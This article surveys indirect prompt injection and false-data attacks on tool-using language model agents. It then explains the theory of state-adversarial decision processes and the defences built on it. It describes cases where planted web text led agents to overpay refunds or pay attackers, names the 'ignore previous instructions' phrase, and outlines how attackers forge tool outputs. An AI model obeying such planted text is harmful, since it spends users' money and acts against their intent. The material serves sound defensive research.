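# Manipulated observations as an attack on tool-using language model agents

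## What does a tool-using agent see, and who can change it?

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose actions and ordinary software to carry them out. The model alone only turns input, usually text, into more text. To find out what is in an inbox or what a flight costs, the agent has to call a tool, which is any software the model can invoke by name, such as a web search, a file reader or a payment service. The agent relies on what the tool returns for its information about the world. Web pages and retrieved documents reach it the same way. These routes are observation channels, and a person who can alter what comes through one of them can alter what the agent does without changing the model or the user's request.

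Security researchers call this problem prompt injection. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions for long-run reward, have their own account of decision-makers who act on manipulated observations. The two fields describe largely the same situation in different terms, and both sets of terms are useful.

### One turn of the agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The agent software sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, a few facts about the machine and, at the end, the user's request. The model can either answer the user or request a tool call, and here it requests the command that prints the README. The software runs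 the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model, whose prompt now includes the file's text, chooses the next action, perhaps an edit. The cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model answers the user instead of requesting another tool call.

When an agent uses a command to read a file, the model sees the text that the command printed, not the file itself. If that text is wrong, the rest of the prompt may not reveal the error. The error also persists, because each new Codex prompt begins with the whole of the previous one. A false output from the third call is still there at the fortieth, unless the conversation has grown so long that the software has replaced it with a shorter version.

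Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, class the developer's and user's prompts as trusted and tool outputs as untrusted, since the agent does not fully control the environment that produces them. Both sit in the same context, with only textual separators between them. Telling the model to ignore the untrusted text would not work in general, because many tasks require the agent to act on what it finds. For example, it may have to follow a configuration file or choose its next step based on whether a test passes. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, call this the Grounding Paradox, in which deferring to outside sources makes a model less likely to invent facts but also exposes it to whoever controls those sources.

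### States, reports and policies

The vocabulary of decision processes is easiest to learn on something small. Take a shop owner who orders milk every evening. The *state* is the number of cartons on the shelf at closing time. The *action* is the number she orders. The *transition* is the rule, partly a matter of chance, that leads from tonight's state and action to tomorrow's state; here it depends on how many customers turn up. The *reward* is the day's profit. A *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count: with γ = 0.9, ten dollars earned tomorrow counts as nine dollars today, and ten dollars the day after as 8.10. A *policy* is a rule that turns what she knows into an action, for instance "order enough to bring the shelf up to twenty". The *value* of a policy from a given state is the total discounted reward she can expect if she starts there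 and keeps to the rule:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here s is the starting state, r₀ is the first day's reward, r₁ is the next day's, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. A policy that earned exactly ten dollars every day forever would have a value of 10 / (1 − 0.9), or one hundred dollars.

Together these pieces make a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

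When the owner goes on holiday, she can no longer see the shelf and orders using the number in a stock-counting app. That number is an *observation*, a signal that depends on the state but is not the state itself, so her problem is now partially observable. Because a clerk may miscount, a sensible policy will consider past counts, deliveries and sales as well as tonight's number.

If a thief empties the shelf, the app still reports the stock accurately. It shows zero, she orders twenty cartons, and the damage is more or less limited to the price of the stolen milk. If someone instead breaks into the app and changes a true count of 2 to 20, the stock is untouched but the report is false. She follows the same rule and orders nothing, so tomorrow's customers find two cartons. Examining her rule would reveal no fault, because ordering nothing would be right if the shelf held 20 cartons. The error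 will recur every evening that the forgery continues.

For a language model agent, the state is the true condition of whatever the task concerns, such as which emails have been received or what refund is due. Actions are tool calls and the final message. Observations are tool outputs, the context holds the history, and the policy is the model together with its surrounding software. Reward fits less well because nobody writes down a number for how well an agent has served its user, so researchers usually check whether the task got done instead. The forged stock count is an example of a state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which an adversary alters what the decision-maker observes but not the true state.

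A web page is part of the world as well as a report about it, so editing a page is a real change to the world. Whether the report is false depends on the fact the task needs. If a page lists a hotel room at 80 dollars and the hotel charges 140, an agent looking for the room's price gets a false report, even though the page really does say 80.

### Commands and false facts

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places text in content the agent will read to make the agent act against its user's intention. The attack is indirect because the attacker never sends the agent messages through the user's channel. It takes two forms.

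In *instruction injection*, the agent obeys the planted text as a command. Google searched public web pages for such text in 2026 and found a harmless case, an invisible instruction in one site's source code for any AI system reading the page to change its conversational tone.

A *false-data attack* supplies wrong facts rather than a command, and the agent continues the user's task relying on them. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that settles disputes on an online marketplace. The user asks it to resolve a complaint about a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises 899.99 dollars. The buyer's evidence lists the authorised total as 1,074.99 dollars. An agent that accepts this figure still does the user's task with the usual tools in the usual order, but it pays out 175 dollars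 too much.

The buyer could also have plainly demanded the larger sum, which would be instruction injection with the same result. Zhang and colleagues built their tests on this observation, holding the task and the harmful outcome fixed while varying which of the agent's beliefs the planted text targets. Their list of beliefs is drawn from partially observable decision problems. One version targets the objective, which is the familiar command. Others misstate the rule for choosing an action (policy adds repair costs to refunds), the consequences of an action (a smaller refund will trigger a chargeback), the available actions (the system cannot process less), the meaning of an observation (the displayed figure leaves out an allowance) or the current state.

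The boundary between injection and ordinary error is less settled. Zhang and colleagues class planted text as an injection, whatever its wording, if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. In the refund case, the order record determines the amount, so the buyer has no authority over it and the planted text is an injection. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, Zhang and colleagues would class a lie about the damage as misinformation, because it would come from the source the user named. This distinction is reasonable for a fair test, since it guarantees that the agent had the means to know better. For the user, though, misinformation is if anything worse, because the context may contain nothing that contradicts it. A false-data attack in the broad sense includes both.

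Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, also split indirect prompt injection in two, but their second category is narrower. They divide what the model receives into instructions I, trusted data D_T, which the tool itself generates, and untrusted data D_U, which outsiders can write. The attacker's text always enters through D_U. In instruction injection, the model responds nearly as if that text were part of I. In agent data injection, their second category, it responds nearly as if the text were part of D_T. For example, an attacker might format the body of one email so that the model mistakes part of it for a separate email from a colleague. Many false-data attacks don't need this disguise, because an agent that already relies on a page can be misled by a wrong price in an ordinary sentence.

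### Who can write what

The content author's position is the least demanding for an attacker. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an attacker who needs only to place content somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page, an email or a database record. But in Choi and colleagues' email example, an outsider controls only the subject and body of a message, while the mail service sets the sender field and the identifier. The attackers Zhang and colleagues model are legitimate participants, such as vendors or buyers, who plant their text in advance, do not know exactly what the user will ask and cannot watch the agent work.

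A site's operator can write much more of a page than a visitor who leaves a comment, including parts that no human reader sees. Operators also seem to have written most of the injections already online. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and confirmed 12,075 injections. Site operators had written 80.6% of them. Another 17.6% came from third parties whose material a site hosts, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% came from comments and similar user posts.

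An attacker who influences search or retrieval ranking can change which pages the agent opens without altering anyone else's page. They can do this by manipulating a search engine or by adding documents to the store from which the agent retrieves. They could in principle mislead the agent using only accurate pages, by pushing unrepresentative ones to the top, but attackers tend to write a page themselves and then promote it.

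An attacker who controls the tool or its connection to the agent is in the strongest position. This attacker can forge the sender field and the order record as easily as the body of an email, and can fit each false response to the call that prompted it. Zhan and colleagues name this adversary the Man-in-the-Tool and simulate it with software that intercepts and alters tool responses before they reach the agent. The attacker still has no access to the model's weights, internal state or system prompt. The paper's definition is broad enough to include search manipulation. Zhan and colleagues judge the opportunity greatest where agents discover third-party tools through their descriptions or where the retrieval store accepts contributions from users, moderate for web search, and lower for closed deployments that use only fixed interfaces. An attacker who controls the tool is also the closest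 to the adversary in the reinforcement learning theory, who knows the true state and chooses what to show in its place. A real tool operator may also change the world itself, not only what the agent observes. For example, whoever runs a payment tool can send the money elsewhere.

### What is already on the web

Injections are easy to find online and mostly crude. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) reports a scan by the security firm Signals Corps of 217,097,223 page responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 collection. The scan covered only headers, the lines of technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers do not normally display. Of the 7,959 sites whose headers addressed AI systems, nearly all pointed agents to another resource, such as a file written for them. Thirty sites attempted an injection, and 22 of those attempts were pranks.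 Whether this text reaches a model depends on the tool that fetches the page, and many tools may drop the headers.

Her count of sites that identify AI bots may matter more in the long run. On 139 sites, the headers recorded whether the server had classified its visitor as an AI bot, and on 136 of them it had. A server that can identify AI bots can also show them a different page from the one it shows people. If it does, a user who checks the site in a browser will find nothing wrong.

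Khodayari and colleagues' figures suggest a similar scale. They found injections on 9,676 pages in Common Crawl, or about eight in every million addresses searched. Their other sources included two services that scan internet-connected machines. Across all sources, about 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that browsers do not render, and 54 recurring templates accounted for 95% of cases. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections were attempts to extract data. Google also found little sophistication, though its repeated scans showed a 32% rise in its malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no underlying counts, so the rise could be from a very small base.

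All three searches would miss a page that merely gives a wrong price, because it contains none of the text they looked for. Khodayari and colleagues matched pages against 3,963 known phrases of the "ignore previous instructions" type, Google started from similar patterns, and Andrews looked for text addressed to AI. The scans therefore give a rough lower bound on instruction injection and almost no information about how common false-data attacks are.

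The best sign that attackers use false facts comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which describes two campaigns that the security firm Zscaler found on live websites. One site posed as documentation for a Python software library and used keywords chosen to raise its search ranking. Text placed off-screen, and repeated in metadata for search engines, presented a three-dollar licence as the way to clear a programming error. The text included an instruction to pay, which relied on a false claim about what the software required. Zscaler built a test agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 different models. Four of them paid. This setup measures the greatest possible exposure, and Zscaler sells protection against such attacks. The report doesn't show that any agent outside the laboratory paid, because although the attacker's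 cryptocurrency wallet had received money, the amounts were larger than the site asked for.

The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to present the fake page as the official site. One model accepted the page as legitimate when given only that page, and another did so when given the page along with other web sources that did not include the real site. When Zscaler also supplied the real DeBank page, none of the 26 models accepted the fake.

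## What does the theory of manipulated observations prove?

Zscaler tried two forged websites on its test agent. A better forgery might have fooled more of the 26 models, and no number of further trials would establish the worst case. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP, a model in which one can calculate the worst case. Its experiments used simulated robots and video games, not language models, and the attacker made small changes to sensor readings or pixels.

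### What the adversary may do

An SA-MDP has six parts, written (S, A, B, R, p, γ). Five of them make up an ordinary decision process: the set of states S, the set of actions A, the reward R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, the probability p(s′|s, a) of arriving there, and the discount factor γ. The sixth part, B, assigns each true state s a perturbation set B(s), which contains the observations that the adversary may show in that state.

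The adversary is a rule ν that picks an observation ν(s) from the allowed set B(s). The agent receives ν(s) instead of s and chooses action a with probability π(a|ν(s)), where π is its policy. The environment then transitions from the true state s.

Suppose the shop owner's app rejects any count more than five cartons away from the truth. On a night with 2 cartons left, a forger can show her 7 but not 20. Some such limit is necessary, because an adversary without one can hide the true state completely, and the problem may become trivial. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the adversary knows the agent's policy exactly and follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state.

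Two older models look similar. In the first, the *robust* Markov decision process, the agent sees the true state, but the transition probabilities are the worst for it within an allowed set. The owner would read an accurate count but face the worst plausible run of customers. This model suits a robot whose limbs turn out heavier than they were in the simulator.

In a partially observable process, errors in the reports occur with fixed probabilities. A clerk who miscounts one night in ten does so whatever the owner's ordering rule is, but a forger can change the forgery when the owner changes her rule. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) note in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* that the observation probabilities then depend on the adversary's policy, which a standard partially observable process cannot represent.

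### Computing the worst case

Take a fixed policy π and let Ṽ(s) be its value from state s when the adversary does as much harm as possible. Zhang and colleagues show that Ṽ satisfies this equation:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′) ]

The square brackets contain the reward for this step plus the discounted worst-case value of the next state. The sum over s′ averages this quantity over the possible next states, and the sum over a averages it over the actions the agent might take on seeing ŝ. The minimum selects the false observation that makes this average lowest. The false observation ŝ appears only in π, while p and R depend on the true state s.

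Ṽ is on both sides of the equation, so one solves it by putting any guess on the right, calculating the left side for every state, and repeating with the result as the next guess. The results approach the same answer from any first guess because the calculation is a contraction. If two guesses differ by at most 10 in any state and γ is 0.9, they differ by at most 9 after one round. For any given ŝ, the immediate rewards are the same in both calculations and cancel, which leaves γ times an average of the old differences. Taking the minimum cannot make this difference larger. With γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds reduce the initial error to 1% of its original size.

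Once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its actions are the observations it can show the agent, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Any such process, at least with finitely many states and actions, has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state. So a single deterministic adversary is the worst possible for the agent from every starting state.

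That adversary has to plan ahead. Many early attacks pushed the agent off its preferred action at each step. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives a grid world where this fails. The route to the goal and the route to a trap pass through the same square, and both continue to the right from there. An attack that always disrupts the preferred action stops the agent from moving right at that square, which also keeps it out of the trap. The optimal adversary would let the agent move right. The paper's own attack first trains a separate policy to earn as little reward as possible, then alters the victim's observations so that the victim imitates that policy.

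### An example with three states

Zhang and colleagues show what an optimal adversary can do in a world with three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions. One action stays put, and the other moves from S1 to S2, S2 to S3, or S3 to S1. The agent receives a reward of 1 for moving in S1 or staying in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. (The paper's appendix prints some of the transitions inconsistently, but these rules reproduce its values.) With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a total discounted value of 100.

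Without an attack, the best policy is to move out of S1 and then stay put, which earns 1 at every step. Suppose an adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one. The adversary shows S2 when the true state is S1, and S1 when it is S2 or S3. The agent therefore stays when it is in S1 and moves when it is in S2 or S3, earning nothing in either case. The policy's value falls from 100 to 0, whichever state the agent starts in.

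An agent that flips a coin at each step earns half a point per step on average, for a value of 50. The adversary cannot reduce this, because the agent's choices do not depend on what it observes.

| Policy | Value from S1 | Value from S2 | Value from S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally optimal, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Normally optimal, under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay, under attack | 0 | 100 | 100 |
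| Always move, under attack | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Coin flip, under attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move one time in ten, under attack | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Move one time in a hundred, under attack | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |

The first negative result is that a deterministic policy may not be enough. In an ordinary decision process, every random policy has a deterministic one that is at least as good in every state. Here the agent has two choices for each of three observations, which gives eight deterministic policies without memory. Six use both actions, and the adversary can reduce the reward of each to zero by showing whichever state triggers the wrong action. Always moving does worse than the coin flip from every state, while always staying does better from S2 and S3 but gets no reward from S1. So no deterministic policy matches the coin flip in all three states.

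The second is that there may be no memoryless policy, random or not, that is best in every state at once. Always staying earns 100 from S2 and from S3, which is the most any policy can earn. To match this, a policy must stay whenever it sees S2 or S3, and also whenever it sees S1, because the adversary can show S1 in place of either. Such a policy always stays, so it earns 0 from S1, where the coin flip earns 50.

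The last two rows of the table show the trade-off in smaller steps. The paper does not list them, but they follow from the same rules. Moving one time in ten beats the coin flip from every state. Cutting that to one time in a hundred gains about 19 points when starting from S2 and 8 from S3, but loses about 18 from S1. Which of the two is better depends on where the agent is likely to start.

Manipulated observations are hard to defend against because one observation can stand for several true states, and the agent must act the same way in all of them. An agent that sees the true state doesn't have this problem. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a result that, when the attack acts on the transitions instead, a standard procedure converges to the optimal policy against the worst attack, at least when the states can be listed in a table.

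The example shows that an optimal policy may not exist. But its adversary has no limits and could show S1 forever, so no memoryless agent in this world can benefit from its observations. A perturbation set is normally meant to rule out this extreme case. The result also concerns policies that are best from *every* state. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that if the probability of each starting state is known, a best policy exists among those that may use memory. They also show that, even with memory, there is not always one policy that is best from every starting state.

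### Is the missing optimal policy a rare case?

In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) limit the adversary to showing states that have the same best action as the true state. The ordinary optimal policy is then also the best robust policy, so the agent gives up no performance to be robust. This is because the best action for the state it sees is also the best action for the state it is in.

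Li and colleagues then argue that the restriction removes very little of the state space. If the best action differs between states in a small neighbourhood, that neighbourhood must lie close to a tie between actions or to a sudden jump in their values. They think such regions make up a tiny part of the state space in complex tasks.

This seems right for pixel noise. Changing every pixel of a Pong screen by a barely visible amount does not move the ball, so the right response stays the same. It is much less convincing for the forged stock count. Changing a 2 to a 20 changes how much milk the owner should order, which is why the forger chose that number. A small share of the state space also does not imply a small share of the damage, since the adversary can wait for the moments that matter. The wrong action does little harm near a tie, but it can do a great deal near a jump, such as the edge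 of a drop.

Li and colleagues argue that, even if the ordinary optimal policy is robust to small noise, trained agents fail under it because training only approximates the optimal action values and standard methods keep the average error small. They construct a task in which a function can be arbitrarily close to the optimal values on average and choose well in nearly every state, yet still have a misleading observation close to every state. They propose training against the largest error instead. On four Atari games, their agents scored almost the same with and without an attack.

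### A limit on the damage

Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the damage, which depends on how much the adversary can change the agent's behaviour. They measure this change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose the owner's rule is to order twenty cartons with 90% probability after one count and 70% after another, and otherwise to order nothing. The distance between the two distributions of orders is 0.2.

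Let δ be the largest such distance between what the policy does on seeing a true state s and what it does on seeing any other observation in B(s), across all states. The bound in the paper is

largest loss of value ≤ α · δ, with α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · max|R|

where max|R| is the size of the largest possible reward or penalty.

An attack on observations has the same effect as a change of policy, because in state s the agent acts on π(·|ν(s)) instead of π(·|s). If the two distributions are at most δ apart, the attack changes the action with probability at most δ at each step. A changed action may alter the immediate reward, and it may also lead to a different state, which can change all later states and rewards. The agent's total value always lies between −max|R|/(1−γ) and +max|R|/(1−γ), so the first changed action can reduce it by at most 2·max|R|/(1−γ). Adding up the probability δ over all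 discounted steps multiplies this by 1/(1−γ), so the attack can reduce the agent's total value by at most 2·max|R|·δ/(1−γ)².

That is slightly larger than the limit in the paper, and the paper's constant seems to contain a slip. The proof relies on an earlier theorem about the gap between two policies, and a factor of 1/(1−γ) appears to be missing from the term for immediate rewards. For example, suppose γ is 0.5, staying in a state gives a reward of 1, and leaving it gives −1 and leads to a second state that gives −1 forever. If an attack raises the chance of leaving at each step from 0 to 1%, the value falls by 0.079. The printed formula puts the limit on this fall at 0.06, and the corrected one puts it at 0.08. At γ = 0.99 the two constants differ by only about 1%, and the training method does not depend on which one is right.

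The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards no larger than 1, α is roughly 20,000. No policy in the three-state world can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative there only if δ is below 0.005. For a deterministic policy, δ is either 0 or 1, so the bound is informative only when δ is 0, in which case it guarantees no loss.

The theory also compares a policy's performance under attack only with the same policy's performance without one. An agent that ignores its observations has δ = 0 and loses nothing to the adversary, but it may perform poorly even without an attack. For example, "always stay" earns nothing from S1 in either case.

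### From the bound to a training method

The bound does offer a target for training. If a smaller δ means a smaller possible loss, the training algorithm can penalise the agent for changing its behaviour too much within B(s). For each state the agent visits, the algorithm searches for the observation in B(s) that would change the agent's action distribution most. It then adds the size of that change, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the quantity it minimises.

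The exact penalty depends on the learning algorithm. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method, a robot's movements are often drawn from a bell curve centred on a preferred action. The penalty then grows with the squared distance between the preferred actions before and after the false observation. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a value for every action and takes the action with the highest value, so the penalty applies when a false observation could give another action the highest value.

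The worst observation is hard to find. Zhang and colleagues tried a noisy gradient search and convex relaxation, which calculates an upper limit on how far the network's output can move. With either method, the penalty adds up changes over the states the agent visited, while the bound depends on the worst possible state. A low penalty during training therefore doesn't prove that δ is small.

Zhang and colleagues tested the PPO version on three simulated robots. The adversary could shift each reading by a small amount ε after the readings were rescaled to a common range. They ran five attacks, two of them new, and averaged the scores over 50 episodes. The humanoid robot benefited most. Ordinary PPO scored 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the strongest one. With the penalty and gradient search, it scored 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest one. The one-legged hopper's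 score under attack rose much less, from 733 to 1,403. Because results in reinforcement learning vary a lot between runs, they repeated the training at least 15 times for each robot, and most of the agents trained with the penalty still did better under attack.

The more obvious defence, training the agent on attacked observations, worked badly. A humanoid trained with attacks on half its steps scored 234 even without an attack. This may be partly because the attack used in training was fairly weak.

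In the Atari games, the adversary could change each pixel by one step out of the 255 between black and white. That was enough to lower an ordinary DQN's score in Pong from a perfect 21 to −21, the lowest possible. An agent trained with the penalty still scored 21.

Zhang and colleagues also used convex relaxation to certify individual actions, which means proving that no permitted change to the screen could alter them. They certified every action in Pong, and therefore the score, but only 47.5% of actions in the game RoadRunner. They considered it impossible to certify the total reward for most tasks because the environments are so complicated.

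Later researchers got around part of this by adding random noise to what the agent sees. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) takes this approach. The noise blurs the difference between true and altered observations, which makes it possible to prove a minimum return. The guarantee applies to the noisy version of the policy, against an adversary with a limited total budget for altering the whole sequence of observations.

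### Learning the adversary

A robot with a hundred sensor readings has too many possible states to list, so the worst-case equation can't be solved in a table. But the adversary's problem is an ordinary decision process, so a second network can be trained to solve it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. Their adversary network sees the true state and proposes a change to the observation, which the software trims to fit B(s). The adversary's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The attacker has to run the agent many times but doesn't need access to the agent's network internals.

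The paper separates two sources of weakness. A neural network may misread a slightly altered input, as image classifiers do, but a policy can also be fragile without a network. Zhang and colleagues computed an agent's best policy exactly in a small grid world, then let the adversary misreport the agent's position by one square. The agent had normally walked straight to its goal, but now it repeatedly hit a trap. A smoother network would not have fixed this, because the policy itself relied on the agent's reported position being exactly right.

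The learned adversary was stronger against ordinary PPO agents than any earlier attack. The simulated four-legged Ant robot scored 5,687 without an attack. Robust Sarsa, the best attack from the 2020 paper, steers the agent towards actions estimated to be poor. It reduced the score to 268, and the robot almost stopped moving. The learned adversary reduced the score to −872 by making the robot run the wrong way.

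Zhang and colleagues then used the adversary to train the agent. They alternated between improving the adversary and improving the agent, holding the other fixed each time. While the agent trains, the false observations follow fixed probabilities, so the agent faces a partially observable problem. Because past observations can help in such a problem, some versions of the agent had a memory.

Alternating training alone did not always make an agent robust. For each set-up, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness. Under the strongest of six kinds of attack, an Ant trained by alternation without memory scored 33, compared with 2,511 for an Ant trained with the 2020 penalty and 3,765 for one trained with alternation, memory and a similar penalty. These results fit the idea that the network and the policy each have their own weaknesses.

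Those scores soon fell, because *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced a more efficient way to train the attacker. The earlier adversary has to learn which of all possible observations to show, which is very difficult when the observation is an image. Sun and colleagues split the work between a "director", which learns which way to push the agent's choice of action, and an "actor", which calculates the change to the observation that pushes it furthest that way. A game has a handful of actions and thousands of pixels, so the director has much less to learn. The paper proves that an ideal director yields an optimal adversary, although a trained director only approximates it. Unlike the earlier learned attack, this one needs access to the agent's network.

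In Pong, with pixel changes of just 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, their attack took a DQN agent from 21 to −21. The earlier learned adversary, after the same number of training steps, had only reduced it to 20. On the Ant, Sun and colleagues ran the old and new attacks against the successive defences:

| Ant agent | No attack | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | Director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
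| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| PPO with the 2020 penalty | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Alternation, memory and penalty | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Alternation with director and actor | 5,469 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

The second and third agents had looked robust until someone built a better attack. A score under attack can only show that the true worst case is at least that bad. The same limit applies to the bottom row. For the hopper, the agent trained against the director and actor scored 2,521 under that attack, the strongest overall, but only 1,529 under the older learned adversary.

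Training a second network alongside the agent also takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduces WocaR-RL, which trains the agent without an attacker. It estimates the policy's worst-case value directly and has the agent improve that estimate along with its ordinary reward. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) adapts alternating training to algorithms that learn from stored experience, which usually need fewer new trials.

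Nearly all of this work defines B(s) as every observation within a small distance ε of the true one. According to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the best defences against attacks within this limit now use diffusion models, a kind of image generator that can clean up a corrupted observation, and they work even when ε is large. Newer attacks therefore drop the distance limit. For example, a Pong screen with the ball drawn in the wrong place looks normal and differs from the true screen in only a few pixels, but those pixels change completely, so the false screen lies far outside the small B(s) of the earlier experiments.

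## How much does memory help, and can an attack stay undetected?

An agent that remembers its earlier observations and actions can detect some false observations. In Pong, for example, the ball cannot cross the court between two frames, so if one screen shows it at one end and the next shows it at the other, one of them must be false. An agent that sees only the latest screen cannot notice this. To fool an agent with memory, an attacker has to keep each false observation consistent with the ones before it.

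### Narrowing down the true state

Suppose again that the shop owner's app rejects any count more than five cartons from the truth. Tonight it shows 12, so the shelf holds between 7 and 17 cartons. She orders ten, and her customers always buy between 8 and 12 a day, so tomorrow evening the shelf will hold between 5 and 19. If the app shows 22 that evening, the true count must be between 17 and 27, and only 17, 18 and 19 fit both reports. If she didn't remember the previous night's count, she would have to consider all eleven counts from 17 to 27. If the app showed 25, no count would fit, so she would know that either the app or one of her assumptions was wrong.

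This procedure is *belief tracking*. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, built a defence on it. Their agent maintains a set M of states that could be the true one, starting with every state compatible with the first observation. After each action a, the agent replaces the states in M with all the states that a could lead to from them. It then removes those that are incompatible with the next observation ŝ:

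new M = { s′ : p(s′|s, a) > 0 for some s in M, and ŝ is in B(s′) }

If the agent has the correct dynamics p and perturbation sets B, the true state passes both tests every time and so stays in M.

M does not show which of its members is most likely, so Sun and Zheng's agent prepares for the worst of them. It takes the action a with the highest value of

min over m in M of Q(m, a)

where Q(m, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state m and continuing from there. The shop owner would work out, for each possible order, her profit if the shelf held 17, 18 or 19 cartons. She would note the lowest of the three figures and place the order whose lowest figure was highest.

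Computing M exactly is impractical when states are continuous and have many dimensions. Sun and Zheng instead trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, to produce a set of guesses about the true state. They tested it in a grid world where the agent looks for gold and avoids a bomb. The attacker could shift the agent's reported position by up to 0.5. An ordinary DQN scored 156.5 without an attack and −53 under a gradient-based one. Under the same attack, a DQN trained with the 2020 smoothness penalty scored −100 and the belief-tracking agent scored 176.

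The method seems to need both history and the worst-case rule. The worst-case rule alone scored −71 and history alone scored 45.7, but these scores varied too much across the ten test episodes to show which part matters more. Sun and Zheng also report strong results in Atari games, but those don't show that memory helps, because the "belief" there was a set of cleaned-up versions of the current screen, produced by a diffusion model. In Pong, under the strongest attack, cleaning alone scored 18.8 and cleaning with the worst-case rule scored 19.3.

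### The price of assuming the worst

Sun and Zheng's agent uses the worst-case rule both when it learns Q and when it acts. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) asked which use protects the agent. If the protection came from learning, an agent could train with the worst-case rule and then act by the ordinary rule, which is faster.

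Venkatesh and colleagues ran their main test on a five-by-five grid with gold worth 10, a bomb worth −10 and a penalty of 1 per step. The attacker could report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. They trained one set of agents to learn pessimistic values and another to learn ordinary values from the same kind of attacked experience, then ran every agent under both rules for acting. For each of 500 training runs, they recorded the agent's lowest average return across tests with each of 21 trained attackers and with no attacker. Acting by the worst-case rule improved this figure in 89.6% of runs for agents with pessimistic values and in 76.4% for agents with ordinary ones. When both sets of agents acted by the worst-case rule, those with pessimistic values did better in 65.4% of runs.

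So most of the protection comes from what the agent does when it makes a decision. A smaller experiment on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, also suggests this. Random noise in the readings cut an ordinary network's score from the maximum of 500 to 291. When Venkatesh and colleagues added belief tracking and the worst-case rule to the same network, without retraining it, its score returned to 500.

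The clearest evidence for memory itself comes from a continuous version of the grid, with ten training runs per agent:

| Agent | No attack | Attack fitted to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 4.1 | −20.8 |
| Worst-case rule, latest observation only | −0.6 | −26.0 |
| Worst-case rule with belief tracking | 3.7 | 2.0 |

Without history, the worst-case rule performed worse than no defence, because the agent had to allow for so many possible positions that it could hardly act sensibly in any of them.

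On the five-by-five grid, even belief tracking left the agent too cautious. With no attacker present, an ordinary agent averaged 7.35 and the fully pessimistic one −687. The pessimistic agent received only true reports, but it still had to allow for each one being a cell off. On average, 3.6 cells remained possible, some of them next to the bomb, and in about 70% of episodes the agent wandered until the 1,000-step limit. In 268 of the 500 runs, its worst result came when nobody was attacking it. Under attack, only about 2.5 cells remained possible, probably because false reports contradict one another more often than true ones.

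Venkatesh and colleagues suspect the grid is too small for an error of one cell. The agent on the continuous grid lost little performance when it wasn't under attack, and the CartPole agent lost none. The researchers suggest using the worst-case rule only when the belief is wide or the best two actions are close, but they have not tested this.

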